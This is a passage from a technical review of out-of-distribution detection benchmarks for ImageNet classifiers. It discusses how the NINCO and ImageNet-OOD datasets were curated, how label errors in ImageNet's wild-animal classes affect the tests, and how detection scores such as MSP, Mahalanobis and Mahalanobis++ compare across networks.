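A third approach, common in open-set recognition, is to train on some species in a single dataset and keep the others as unknowns. Each species has its own label in the same list, so nobody has to decide whether one falls under the name of another.

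Vaze and colleagues did this in the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Besides the ImageNet sets described earlier, it has three specialist parts, which cover bird species, aircraft models and car models. Like the ImageNet part, each has an easy and a hard group of unknown classes.

*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used this part of the benchmark to test a change to label smoothing, a common training technique. A training label normally gives all the weight to the correct class. Label smoothing moves a little of that weight to the other classes, usually by the same amount for every image. *SmoothOperator* smooths more when the network recognizes an image easily and less when another class is a close competitor. This pulls difficult images more strongly toward their own class.

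They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs of scenes, so it had not already learned to classify ImageNet's birds. The table compares the AUROC of an ordinary classifier using MSP with the best AUROC among the combinations of training method and score they tried, with and without the new smoothing. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, easy | Best result, easy | Ordinary classifier, hard | Best result, hard |
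|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73.2% | 83.2% | 68.4% | 72.6% |
| Aircraft | 76.9% | 87.0% | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| Cars | 87.5% | 91.0% | 79.5% | 81.6% |

Similar species remain difficult even when the labels are undisputed. On birds, the best method beat the ordinary classifier by ten points on easy unknowns but only about four on hard ones. The new smoothing contributed little to these gains. With the training method that did best on hard birds, it raised the AUROC from 72.2% to 72.6%.

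Benchmarks that hold out some classes of bird, aircraft or car can't replace NINCO, because they test a classifier trained only on birds, aircraft or cars. A classifier trained on ImageNet has to handle 1,000 classes at once, some as narrow as a single species and others as broad as "mushroom". Holding out classes also separates in from out cleanly only if the labels are correct, and a photograph of one bird labelled as another could still be put in the wrong group.

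### Wrong labels among the known animals

All these decisions assume that the images in each ImageNet class match the class name. For wild animals, this is often untrue, because members of the public confirmed the labels, and few people can tell a rock crab from other crabs.

To measure how often the labels were wrong, Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 people with at least graduate-level training in the relevant animals. Two postdoctoral primate researchers and a zookeeper, for example, checked the primates. The audit covered all 50 validation images in each of the 269 wild-animal classes (13,450 in total), but excluded domestic breeds and two extinct animals.

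Two or three specialists usually reviewed each set of classes independently, though one set of bird classes had a single reviewer. The majority decided whether an image's label was correct, and a tie kept the existing label. Agreement was fairly high, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The work cost nearly $10,000.

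The specialists judged 12.3% of the images mislabelled. The rate ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles, and was higher for classes that name a single species (15.5%) than for broader classes (9.2%). This matters for NINCO because its closest decisions about what to include often depend on telling two species apart.

In 16 classes, at least half of the images were wrong. The five worst were:

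| Known class | Images with the wrong label |
|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% |
| Rock crab | 96% |
| Tailed frog | 96% |
| Kit fox | 92% |
| Goldfinch (*Carduelis carduelis*) | 90% |

Some labeling errors in ImageNet come from ambiguous class names. A kit fox is a particular species, but "kit" also means a young fox, and the class mostly shows young foxes of other species. Just over half of the "leaf beetle" images are wrong, mostly because they show other beetles sitting on leaves. Other labeling errors come from which photos are common online. The black-footed ferret is endangered and rarely photographed, so almost all of the images in its class show pet ferrets indoors.

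A test based only on species would count a pet ferret as unknown, although the network has probably learned the class largely from pet ferrets. The training images came from the same collection process, so they are likely to contain similar errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues' keyword rule avoids this mistake because the class also has the plain keyword "ferret". The keyword "goldfinch" also covers the American goldfinch, which appears in most of the wrong goldfinch images.

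Checking an animal against a class's keywords doesn't help when the mislabeled images show an animal with a different name. In the "centipede" class, 60% of the images are mislabeled, and most of those show millipedes or furry caterpillars. A millipede fits no keyword of "centipede", so a careful author would label it OOD. But if a network was trained on many millipedes labeled "centipede", accepting a millipede as in-distribution would be consistent with its training labels.

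The same could be true of the fur seal. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images on average. If a tenth of the "sea lion" images showed fur seals, the network would have seen roughly 130 fur seals with the wrong label. Sea lion is not among the ten worst classes in the audit, but an error rate much lower than theirs could still affect the result. It would still be correct to count a fur seal as OOD, but if the detector accepted one as in-distribution, the cause might be labelling errors in the training data more than a weakness in the detector's score.

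Mislabelled validation images cause a separate problem, because the test uses them as known images. Luccioni and Rolnick note that some show animals from no ImageNet class, and Rozumnyi and colleagues later built Fi-ImageNet-1K from labelling errors of this kind. If a detector correctly gives such an image a low score, the test counts it as a missed known image.

Wrong labels could substantially affect the FPR. The audit found about 1,650 of them, or 3.3% of the 50,000 validation images. The usual threshold allows a detector to reject 5% of the known images, or 2,500. If every mislabelled animal were truly unknown and received a very low score, these images would account for about two-thirds of the allowed rejections. The threshold would drop, and more OOD images would pass.

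The real effect must be smaller, because many of the mislabeled images show another ImageNet class. For example, some of the "crane" photographs show egrets, and many of the mislabeled "leaf beetle" images show ladybugs. Luccioni and Rolnick don't report how many of the 1,650 images fall outside all 1,000 classes, so the size of the error is unknown.

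## How the images are checked by hand

Even if fur seals are judged distinct from ImageNet's sea lion class, a photograph of a fur seal may also show an object from another ImageNet class. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked at every image before including it in NINCO. Yang and colleagues, whose ImageNet-OOD is more than five times as large, put most of their effort into choosing classes and looked closely at only some of the images. The two datasets therefore probably contain different kinds of errors.

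### One class, from source to finished set

NINCO's images of Galápagos fur seals come from the Species collection, where the photographs with that label form what Bitterwolf and colleagues call a base class. They looked for base classes that were varied, difficult and clearly outside ImageNet. They didn't choose at random, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might be given.

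After deciding that fur seals were outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the researchers checked the photographs one at a time. To help them remember the classes, they displayed the five that a vision transformer ranked highest for each photograph. They removed a photograph if any part of an object from the 1,000 classes was visible, or if they couldn't tell whether one was.

For most fur seals the top guess was probably "sea lion", which didn't help because the checkers had already settled whether fur seals belong in that class. The lower guesses may have been more useful. Fur seals rest on rocky coasts, and "seashore" is an ImageNet class that a checker concentrating on the animal could easily forget. Sea lions also live in the Galápagos and could appear in the same picture.

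Photographs without a fur seal were also removed. iNaturalist has many photographs of tracks and remains because its users record signs of an animal as well as the animal itself. After these checks, 91 fur seal photographs were left.

The same process produced all 64 classes. The image counts below are rounded to the nearest ten, except for the total.

| Source | Classes | Images | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
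| Species | 35 | 3,320 | Galápagos fur seal, marbled newt |
| Flickr and other websites | 8 | 620 | fireworks, high heels |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 7 | 610 | donuts, French fries |
| MyNursingHome (indoor objects) | 4 | 400 | door, walker |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 4 | 370 | pyramid, stapler |
| Places | 3 | 260 | field road, sky |
| iNaturalist directly | 2 | 200 | caracal, skipper caterpillar |
| ImageNet-21K | 1 | 100 | bagpipe |
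| Total | 64 | 5,879 | |

More than half of the classes have exactly 100 images, but the sizes range from 31 to 176. One image wrongly included because of an overlooked object can change the FPR by about three percentage points in a class of 31, but by only one point in a class of 100.

### Why they trusted the species names

More than half of NINCO's images come from iNaturalist, directly or through Species, and Bitterwolf and colleagues generally accepted the species names given there. They describe the data as curated by experts and very reliable, but they didn't measure how often the names are wrong.

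On iNaturalist, the person who uploads a photograph proposes a name, often one suggested by the site's image-recognition software. Other users then confirm it or propose a different one. An observation can become "research grade" once at least two people have identified it and more than two-thirds of them agree on the species. Many of these users are specialists, but anyone can propose a name. Users can see the names already proposed, so their agreement isn't fully independent.

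Recent work supports trusting these names over those from ordinary paid labelers, though it doesn't give an error rate. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabeled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using iNaturalist as a reference for similar species, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They conclude that generic crowdsourcing can't match the curation on such sites. This fits the earlier finding that 12.3% of ImageNet's wild-animal images, which crowd workers labeled, have wrong labels.

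The curators of NINCO are machine-learning researchers, and if they had overruled iNaturalist's users, they would probably have added more errors than they removed. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, a 2026 study, describes a relabeling of 625 ImageNet classes that left out most wild animals because they are so hard to identify.

Most wrong species names would also do no harm. If someone has confused two species of octopus, the photograph is still out-of-distribution, because ImageNet-1K has no octopus class. A wrong name matters when the animal belongs to an ImageNet-1K class, as when a photograph labeled "fur seal" shows a sea lion. The vision transformer that had learned both classes classified about 6% of NINCO's fur seals as sea lions, or around five photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues count these as the network's mistakes. They are probably right about most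 of them, but a seal specialist checking the class should look at these photographs first.

Even a correct species name identifies only the organism the user wanted to record. The photo could also show a boat or a beach behind the animal, so the curators still had to search the whole picture.

### How ImageNet-OOD was reviewed

Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand. Most of this work was comparing 13,831 pairs of related classes, which allows about five seconds per pair. They first picked 1,000 classes, then removed those that a classifier might treat as unfamiliar examples of a known class.

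They also selected 50 images at random, apparently for each class. These images seem to make up the final dataset, because 50 images for each of the 637 classes would total 31,850, only 43 more than the 31,807 it contains.

In their appendix, Yang and colleagues describe a final six-hour review of ImageNet-OOD, in which they examined the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet's validation images, as measured by a ResNet-50's internal representation. They removed some whole classes, such as the aqualung, and some individual images. Rozumnyi and colleagues write that every image in both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD was inspected, but Yang and colleagues don't say so in their appendix. Six hours allows about 22 seconds for each of 1,000 images, but only 0.7 seconds for each of the full 31,850, which is too little to search a background for 1,000 kinds of object.

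This review is good at finding pictures that, as a whole, look like a known class. It is much less likely to find a small known object in the background, because the object may have little effect on how close the whole picture is to a validation image. For example, ImageNet-OOD includes the classes "volleyball net" and "windshield wiper", whose pictures may also show volleyballs or cars. Volleyballs and several kinds of car are known classes.

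If ImageNet-OOD started with 50 images per class, the review removed only about 0.1% of the images in the classes that remained. But Volkov and colleagues labeled 33.3% of ImageNet's validation images, which were collected from the web in the same way, with more than one known class. Several thousand ImageNet-OOD images could therefore show a known object.

The best detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried on ImageNet-OOD with their most accurate classifier accepted 18.8% of the images, including any that do show a known object. If it accepts about three-quarters of images that show a known object, as the vision transformer did in the audit of Species and Places, then at most about a quarter of ImageNet-OOD can show one, even if every image it accepted does.

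NINCO should have far fewer errors of this kind. Its remaining errors are more likely to involve objects that the curators overlooked and the displayed guesses did not include, along with some misidentified animals.

### Is automatic filtering circular?

Bitterwolf and colleagues say that an automatic filter cannot replace this manual check, because the filter would already have to solve the problem being tested.

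The argument is convincing for a filter that works like the detectors being tested. The vision transformer, using MSP, accepted every fur seal as in-distribution. If it had been the filter, it would have removed that entire class, one of the hardest in NINCO, and kept any photograph in which it failed to recognize a known object. Both mistakes would make the network look better than it is.

But a filter can use information that the detector lacks. The iNaturalist label already identifies the fur seal, so the filter only has to look for other objects. The filter can also use a network trained on more classes, such as the ImageNet-21K network that recognized most of the fur seals. Automatic filtering is therefore not circular in principle, so calling it "impossible" is too strong.

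Whether filtering works depends on how often the filter is wrong. Volkov and colleagues describe a test with GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, on difficult images where its answer differed from the trained annotators' answer. When the annotators looked again, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases. In the other half, the annotators had been right, so letting the model decide alone would have introduced about as many mistakes as it corrected.

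Newer models may do much better, so people might need to check far fewer images than in 2023. Someone would still have to check a sample by hand to find out how often the models are wrong.

### What the displayed guesses may have changed

People made the decisions for NINCO, with suggestions from a vision transformer. This avoids most of the circularity, but suggestions can still influence the people who see them.

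Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators 20 suggested classes per image, with example pictures. They report that this helped annotators notice objects they might have overlooked, but warn it may also have nudged them toward certain labels. A NINCO curator who reads "seashore" next to a photograph of wet rocks may decide the rocks count as a seashore and remove a usable image.

Someone who relies on five suggestions may also make the opposite mistake by not looking for anything else. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) similarly points out that ReaL, an earlier relabeling of ImageNet based on labels that models had proposed, can miss errors that none of those labels reveal.

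Both mistakes would favor networks similar to the one that made the suggestions. The first removes images that are hard for such a network. The second leaves in known objects that the network doesn't recognize, so it tends to reject those images, and these rejections count as correct.

The effect is probably not large, because vision transformers don't do especially well on NINCO with MSP, which uses the same class probabilities as the suggestions. The best vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K had a mean FPR of 51.1% with MSP, while a convolutional network with the same kind of pretraining had 47.2%. A small bias is still possible, and the curators could have measured it by judging some images before seeing the suggestions.

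### Authors or paid annotators

For many datasets, paid crowd workers or students do this kind of checking. Bitterwolf and colleagues did it themselves, and argue that this let them research each doubtful case and decide similar cases consistently.

The experience of Volkov and colleagues supports them. They trained seven annotators and expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but new questions kept coming up, so they had to revise the rules as the work went on. At first they asked the annotators to label every visible object. Some objects covered only a few dozen pixels and could be recognized only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. They then limited the task to objects that a person notices right away. A crowd worker who follows fixed instructions for a few minutes can't help improve the rules in this way.

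NINCO's rule is stricter, because even a partly visible object from an ImageNet class in the background is enough to exclude an image. The result therefore depends on how carefully the curators looked, and they couldn't have found every such object.

If the curators misjudged what a class includes and applied that judgment consistently, the error affects every photograph in that class. Paid annotators working from the same definition would make the same mistake, but outsiders who judged the classes independently might have noticed it.

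Bitterwolf and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed about an image. That rate would help to estimate how many known objects the checkers missed. Suppose two people check the same photographs separately, each finds 100 with a known object, and 80 of these are the same. The second person found 80% of the first person's images, so each probably finds about 80% of all the images with a known object. The total would then be about 125, and together they found 120, so about five are still in the set. This estimate is too low if both people overlook the same objects, which is likely if they see the same five suggestions.

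### How many errors might remain

A later check of ImageNet itself shows that careful people miss known objects. Volkov and colleagues' annotators had marked 474 validation images as showing no ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined these with more evidence for each image and found an object from an ImageNet class in 197 of them (42%).

NINCO's error rate is almost certainly much lower than 42%. About 48,000 of the 50,000 validation images show a known object, so 197 misses are only about 0.4% of the opportunities to miss one. The percentage is high because the mistakes ended up in a very small group. (The 0.4% leaves out another 2,123 images that the annotators had marked as uncertain.)

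The share of NINCO photographs that still show a known object after the check depends on how many showed one before it and how many of those the curators missed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs show a known object. If the curators miss 5% of those 200, they keep 810 photographs, and 10 of them (1.2%) show a known object. If they miss 20%, they keep 840, and 40 of them (4.8%) do. The miss rate is probably higher for NINCO than for ImageNet, because the known object in NINCO's photographs is usually not the main subject.

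*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces another OOD dataset, did measure the errors left after cleaning. People who had taken no part in collecting or cleaning the data inspected 63,936 of its 3.1 million images and found unexpected objects in 25 of them, or 0.04%. The team controlled how it obtained and photographed the items, which include varieties of grain and dried fruit, so web photographs can't be expected to be as clean. The same method would still work for NINCO. At 20 seconds per image, one outside person could check the whole set in about 33 hours.

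A faster option is to check only the images that a strong detector accepts. *Hard or Mislabeled?* estimates that at least 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test set of images that models fail on, are mislabeled. This suggests that label errors are concentrated among the images that look hardest. The best detector in Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison accepted 16.9% of NINCO, or about 1,000 images, which would take less than six hours to check. This check would miss known objects that the detector doesn't recognize, and a better detector could later be marked wrong for accepting them.

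No later work covered here reports specific errors in NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues used all 5,879 images in 2026 without mentioning any. On the dataset's page, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein show examples of images they kept and removed but list no corrections. The lack of reported errors is weak evidence that the set is clean, because researchers who only want to test a detector have little reason to recheck the images.

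*COSTARR* (2025) offers some outside support for the curators' judgment about the older sets. It describes a check of the Places images that one detector accepted and another rejected. Every one of them clearly overlapped with ImageNet's training images.

### What is lost with the unclear images

Bitterwolf and colleagues discarded unclear images. If nobody can tell whether a shape in the background is a known object, there is no correct answer to compare the detector's decision with. Keeping such images would add errors to the test that the detector didn't cause.

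A detector in use can't discard ambiguous images. A wildlife camera, for example, records animals that are blurred, partly hidden or too far away to identify, and the system still has to accept or reject each picture. NINCO tests detectors only on photographs that a careful person can sort with confidence, so it can't show whether a detector's FPR would be better or worse on ambiguous ones.

The size of this gap depends on where the images come from. In the audit of older test sets, at most 6.7% of a sample was unclear. Fi-ImageNet-1K started from images that other annotators had failed to label, and Rozumnyi and colleagues had to leave out 980 of 2,597 (38%).

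Removing pictures of tracks and remains also narrows the set. A photograph of a seal's bones on bare sand shows no ImageNet object, so it is out-of-distribution and a detector should reject it. Bitterwolf and colleagues left such pictures out because they don't show the animal named by the class. This makes the result for "Galápagos fur seal" easier to interpret, but the set then doesn't test pictures of bones and footprints, which people do upload to species-identification apps.

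Curators could separate pictures of tracks and remains that show no known object from the unclear images. Researchers could give the first group its own false positive rate (FPR). For the unclear images, they could report how often a detector accepts them, without counting acceptance or rejection as an error.

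## Which classes detectors miss, and which detectors do better

Bitterwolf and colleagues used NINCO's hand-checked photographs to test eleven detection scores on 26 classifiers. The best combination of score and classifier had a mean false-positive rate of 27.5%, and the worst had 97.4%. Both the score and the classifier mattered a great deal, and even the best combination did poorly on some classes.

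### Scores that use the logits

MSP depends only on the differences between the logits, so their overall level doesn't affect it. If one logit is 10 and the other 999 are 0, the top class gets 96% of the probability. If every logit falls by 8, to 2 and −8, the top class still gets 96%, even though the network's evidence for every class is weaker.

Two common scores keep the overall level. The maximum logit, or MaxLogit, leaves out the softmax step:

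MaxLogit(x) = max over k of oₖ

Energy adds up the evidence for all the classes:

Energy(x) = log(exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(o₁₀₀₀))

In the example, MaxLogit falls from 10 to 2 and energy from 10.04 to 2.04, so either score could flag the second image.

The logarithm of MSP equals MaxLogit minus energy, which helps explain why MSP wrongly rejects some known images. A photograph of a dog that could be either of two similar breeds might give both a logit of 10 and every other class 0. MSP drops to 49%, while MaxLogit stays at 10 and energy rises slightly to 10.7. ImageNet-1K has many dog breeds, so a detector that flags an image as unknown when two known classes score about equally will reject many ordinary dogs.

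Newer logit scores are designed to use more of this information. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) criticize MaxLogit for ignoring every class except the top one. Their LogitGap score is the average difference between the largest logit and the next-largest ones. It leaves out the lowest logits, which are similar for known and unknown images.

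The proof that LogitGap beats MSP applies only when the logits are first divided by a number above 1,998 (for 1,000 classes). Ordinary MSP doesn't divide them, so the evidence that LogitGap beats it comes from experiments.

### Scores that use the features

The network's final layer computes the logits from a list of numbers called features, written h. A base-size vision transformer has 768 features per image. Feature-based scores use h directly.

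The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image lies from the nearest class average. For each class k, the training images give an average feature list μₖ. They also give one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much images vary around their own class average in each direction. The distance to class k is

dₖ(x) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

and the score is the smallest distance with a minus sign, so that closer images score higher:

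Mahalanobis(x) = −min over k of dₖ(x)

The matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where images of the same class vary less. Suppose they typically vary by 2 units in one direction and by 0.5 in another. An image 2 units from the class average in the first direction has a distance of 2²/2² = 1, which is unremarkable, but the same 2 units in the second direction give a distance of 2²/0.5² = 16.

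Relative Mahalanobis adds a comparison with the training set as a whole. If d₀ is the distance to the average of all training images, using the covariance of all of them together, the score is

RelativeMahalanobis(x) = d₀(x) − min over k of dₖ(x)

An odd photograph may be far from every class and also from the overall ImageNet average. Subtracting its distance to the average from its distance to a class removes what the two distances have in common. The result measures how much better the image fits that class than it fits ImageNet in general.

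ViM, from the 2022 paper that also introduced OpenImage-O, looks for features that known images rarely use. It splits h into a main part, which covers the directions in which training features are largest, and a residual r. With 768 features, the main part has 512 dimensions and the residual has 256. ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant α, chosen so that the result is about as large as a typical top logit, and treats it as the logit of an extra class:

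o₀ = α‖r‖

ViM(x) = −exp(o₀) / (exp(o₀) + exp(o₁) + … + exp(o₁₀₀₀))

The nearest-neighbour score compares the image with individual training images instead of averages. It scales every feature list to length 1 and finds the distance to the 1,000th-closest training image, again with a minus sign. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of the features with the direction of each class average:

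Cosine(x) = max over k of (h · μₖ) / (‖h‖ ‖μₖ‖)

A variant, relative cosine, applies softmax to the 1,000 similarities and takes the largest result. ReAct caps unusually large features and then computes the energy score from them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues count all of these as feature-based. Rozumnyi and colleagues call ViM a hybrid, because it also uses the logits.

None of these scores is guaranteed to separate a fur seal from a sea lion. Measuring the distance to the sea lion average can help only if the network places fur seals away from that average, preferably in a direction in which images of the same class vary little. As in the dog-and-vehicle example, training on the 1,000 classes doesn't require the network to learn the difference between the two animals, though it may learn it anyway, particularly if earlier training included both. Even then, a fur seal image is flagged only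 if it is farther from its nearest class average than 95% of known images are from theirs.

### No score was best for every network

The table shows mean FPRs on NINCO for four of the networks in the 2023 evaluation. Swin V2 is another kind of vision transformer, and BiT is a convolutional network. The first three networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K.

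| Score | Vision transformer | Swin V2 | BiT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9% | 51.1% | 67.8% | 72.4% |
| MaxLogit | 37.8% | 41.1% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 40.0% | 63.2% | 77.9% |
| Energy with ReAct | 38.5% | 37.4% | 57.1% | 97.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 62.8% | 50.0% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 69.5% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 54.8% | 40.7% | 78.6% |
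| Nearest neighbours | 62.7% | 61.9% | 58.0% | 77.9% |
| Cosine | 46.0% | 51.4% | 51.6% | 63.0% |
| Relative cosine | 45.0% | 48.2% | 54.4% | 62.1% |

Each of the four networks has a different best detector. Mahalanobis gave the lowest FPR in the evaluation, but it was best for only two of the 26 networks, both versions of the same vision transformer, and it did worse than MSP for 11. Relative cosine was best for ten networks, more than any other detector.

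Relative Mahalanobis was the most reliable of the distance scores. It beat MSP on 22 of the 26 networks and trailed it by at most about six points on the other four. Few other scores improved on MSP so consistently. On ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues found little gain over MSP.

The nearest-neighbour score did worse than MSP on the transformer, even though it uses the same features as Mahalanobis. One reason may be that it uses the distance to the 1,000th neighbour. Each class has about 1,280 training images, so even for a typical known image, the 1,000th neighbour may lie at the edge of the image's class or outside it.

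The ranking was different on the older test sets, where ViM was the best score for the transformer and relative Mahalanobis came sixth. On NINCO, Mahalanobis came first and relative Mahalanobis second. Vision transformers pretrained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions, also had the best MSP results on the older sets, but on NINCO they fell behind a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

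### Fur seals, donuts and gramophones

The transformer's mean FPR of 27.5% with Mahalanobis describes few of the 64 classes well. In 29 classes the FPR was below 10%, and in 17 it was above 50%. These are some of the hardest:

| NINCO class | Similar known class | FPR with MSP | FPR with Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 100% | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | barn spider | 90% | 91% |
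| Donuts | bagel | 81% | 84% |
| Marbled newt | common newt | 90% | 82% |
| Lumholtz's tree-kangaroo | wallaby | 68% | 79% |
| Chicken quesadilla | burrito | 86% | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 67% | 69% |

Mahalanobis gives little or no improvement on these classes. Its advantage comes from other unknown objects that MSP accepts but that have no such close counterpart. With MSP, the transformer accepted 97% of the photographs of one cyanobacterium, 76% of the redbreast sunfish and 65% of rosybells, a flowering plant. With Mahalanobis, it accepted 3%, 2% and 0%.

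MaxLogit also helps mainly on the easier classes. It cut the FPR for the sunfish from 76% to 12% but raised it for the marbled newt from 90% to 94%.

Some of the mistakes involve animals that only a specialist could tell apart, but others involve foods that most people can distinguish, such as donuts and bagels, or spaghetti bolognese and carbonara. The transformer also accepted 82% of photographs of a glass of milk and 80% of photographs of high heels.

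The fur seal is the most extreme case. Mahalanobis missed 89 of the 91 photographs, and even ViM, the best of the eleven scores on this class, missed 69. Yet the ImageNet-21K classifier had recognised the animal in 92% of the same photographs, so the failure isn't simply due to a lack of visual information.

That leaves at least two explanations for the failure. Training for the 1,000-class task may have weakened the distinction because the final classifier no longer needed it, or the features may still contain the distinction but the distance score gives it too little weight. The experiment doesn't separate the two, but a researcher could do so by training a simple classifier to tell fur seals from sea lions using only the 1,000-class network's features. If that classifier succeeded, a better score could in principle detect the fur seals without any change to the network.

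Some other failures clearly come from the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues also published per-class results for a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With MSP it accepted none of NINCO's gramophones and 6% of its fire extinguishers, but with Mahalanobis it accepted 88% of the gramophones and 74% of the fire extinguishers. Cosine similarity, which uses the same features and class averages as Mahalanobis, accepted only 0% and 2%. The network's features evidently distinguished these objects from the known classes, but the Mahalanobis distance did not reflect the difference.

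The same score can also fail on different classes depending on the network. With Mahalanobis, the transformer accepted 8% of the long-tailed silverfish and the ConvNeXt accepted 92%. On the transformer, relative Mahalanobis did worse than plain Mahalanobis on cupcakes, accepting 84% of them compared with 35%.

### What pretraining changed

The evaluation included two versions of several networks, one trained only on ImageNet-1K and one pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table gives each version's mean FPR with MSP and with the score that worked best for it.

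| Network | MSP, 1K only | MSP, with 21K | Best score, 1K only | Best score, with 21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 69.5% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| BiT | 78.8% | 67.8% | 64.1% | 40.7% |
| Swin V2 | 69.9% | 51.1% | 60.0% | 37.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.7% | 47.2% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 65.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% | 45.4% |
| DeiT3 | 67.3% | 61.8% | 56.9% | 47.7% |

Pretraining helped every pair, partly because it usually makes networks classify known images more accurately. With MSP, more accurate networks also tend to have lower FPRs.

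Accuracy no longer predicts detection performance well when each network uses its best score. The twelve networks trained only on ImageNet-1K all had best FPRs between 54% and 64%, although their accuracy ranged from 78% to 85%. The pretrained BiT is only 82% accurate, but with ViM it had a lower FPR than all twelve. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-21K pretraining also produces better features for this task, which feature-based scores can use but MSP can't.

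This extra benefit depended heavily on the network. The transformer gained 30 points with its best score and 18 with MSP, while EfficientNetV2 gained 9 with its best score and 15 with MSP.

More data and higher accuracy did not guarantee better detection. A vision transformer pretrained with CLIP and then trained on ImageNet-1K reached 86.6% accuracy, slightly above the 86.0% of the transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but its best FPR was 49.1%, compared with 27.5% for the ImageNet-21K model. Adding a stage of training on about 12,000 ImageNet classes raised the CLIP model's accuracy to 87.2% and lowered its best FPR to 40.1%, still much higher than the ImageNet-21K model's.

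An EfficientNet trained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection, with labels generated by another network, reached 86.8% accuracy. Its best FPR was 55.7%, slightly worse than the 53.7% for the same architecture trained only on ImageNet-1K.

The two versions of CLIP evaluated without any training on ImageNet's labels did even worse, with mean FPRs between 67% and 80%. CLIP can classify an image without examples of the classes by comparing the image with the text of each class name.

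### Black images and other unit tests

A detector should have no trouble with a completely black image, which a camera might produce because of a fault or a covered lens. Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 tests of this kind, with 400 artificial images each. They include:

- plain black, white, grey and coloured images
- images divided into coloured stripes
- several kinds of random noise, some of it blurred
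- ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled

Bitterwolf and colleagues call these unit tests, after the small checks used in software testing. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. The results don't count toward the NINCO average, because an average could hide a complete failure on one simple kind of input. They suggest reporting the number of failed tests alongside the average.

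ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. With Mahalanobis, the pretrained ConvNeXt accepted every black, white and grey image. It accepted only 2.8% of the images of a single random colour, so a test on those alone would have missed the problem. ViM accepted every white image on the vision transformer, even though it had one of the better NINCO results there.

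Cosine and relative cosine were much more reliable. Each failed several tests on only 7 of the 26 networks. MSP could also fail. On the ConvNeXt without pretraining, it accepted 60.5% of the images with horizontal stripes. The transformer with Mahalanobis, which had the best NINCO result, passed all 17 tests.

These failures are easier to fix than confusion between similar species, because a system could check for a blank image before running the detector. But they also suggest a problem with the distance scores, since an image with no content should not lie close to any class average.

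### How Mahalanobis++ changes the distance

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced the problem to the length (norm) of the feature vector, ‖h‖. The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same shape and spread for every class. If that were true, vectors with around a thousand features would differ very little in length within a class. But in most of the networks they examined, the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes.

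Images with short feature vectors get small distances whatever they show, which distorts the score. Müller and Hein tested this on a Swin V2 network by rescaling the feature vectors of NINCO's images and leaving those of the ImageNet validation images unchanged. The detector rejected every NINCO image when the vectors were doubled in length, and accepted every one when they were cut to about half. It even accepted vectors shrunk to zero, which contain no information about the image.

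Black and single-colour images produce little activity in a network, so their feature vectors are short. This explains many of the failed unit tests. Vector length alone wouldn't make a good detector, because natural out-of-distribution photographs such as NINCO's often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet's.

Mahalanobis++ removes the length by dividing each feature list by it:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

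The method then computes the class averages and the covariance matrix from the rescaled training features, and the distance formula stays the same. It requires no retraining and has no setting to tune.

Like Mahalanobis++, cosine similarity ignores the length of the feature vector, but it treats all directions alike, whereas Mahalanobis++ gives more weight to directions in which images of the same class vary little. Rescaling the features is not enough on its own. The nearest-neighbour score also rescales them, but its average FPR on NINCO across the 44 networks in the study was 61.5%, against 42.9% for Mahalanobis++.

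The assumption that all classes have the same spread also fits better afterwards. For Swin V2, Müller and Hein's measure of how much individual classes deviate from it fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The known images the detector wrongly rejected came from 728 classes, up from 634. A random 5% of the validation images would come from about 920 classes, so some classes still get more than their share of the rejections.

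The table shows FPRs on NINCO for some of the 44 networks. All those named were pretrained on ImageNet-21K except the CLIP transformer, which had the extra stage on 12,000 classes. Some are different versions of the networks in the 2023 evaluation, so the figures don't match exactly.

| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2, large | 38.7% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
| EVA-02, large | 29.0% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
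| Swin V2, base | 48.2% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| CLIP vision transformer, base | 49.7% | 57.2% | 35.8% |
| Vision transformer, base, "augreg" | 56.8% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| Vision transformer, base, "augreg2" | 62.1% | 69.8% | 45.9% |
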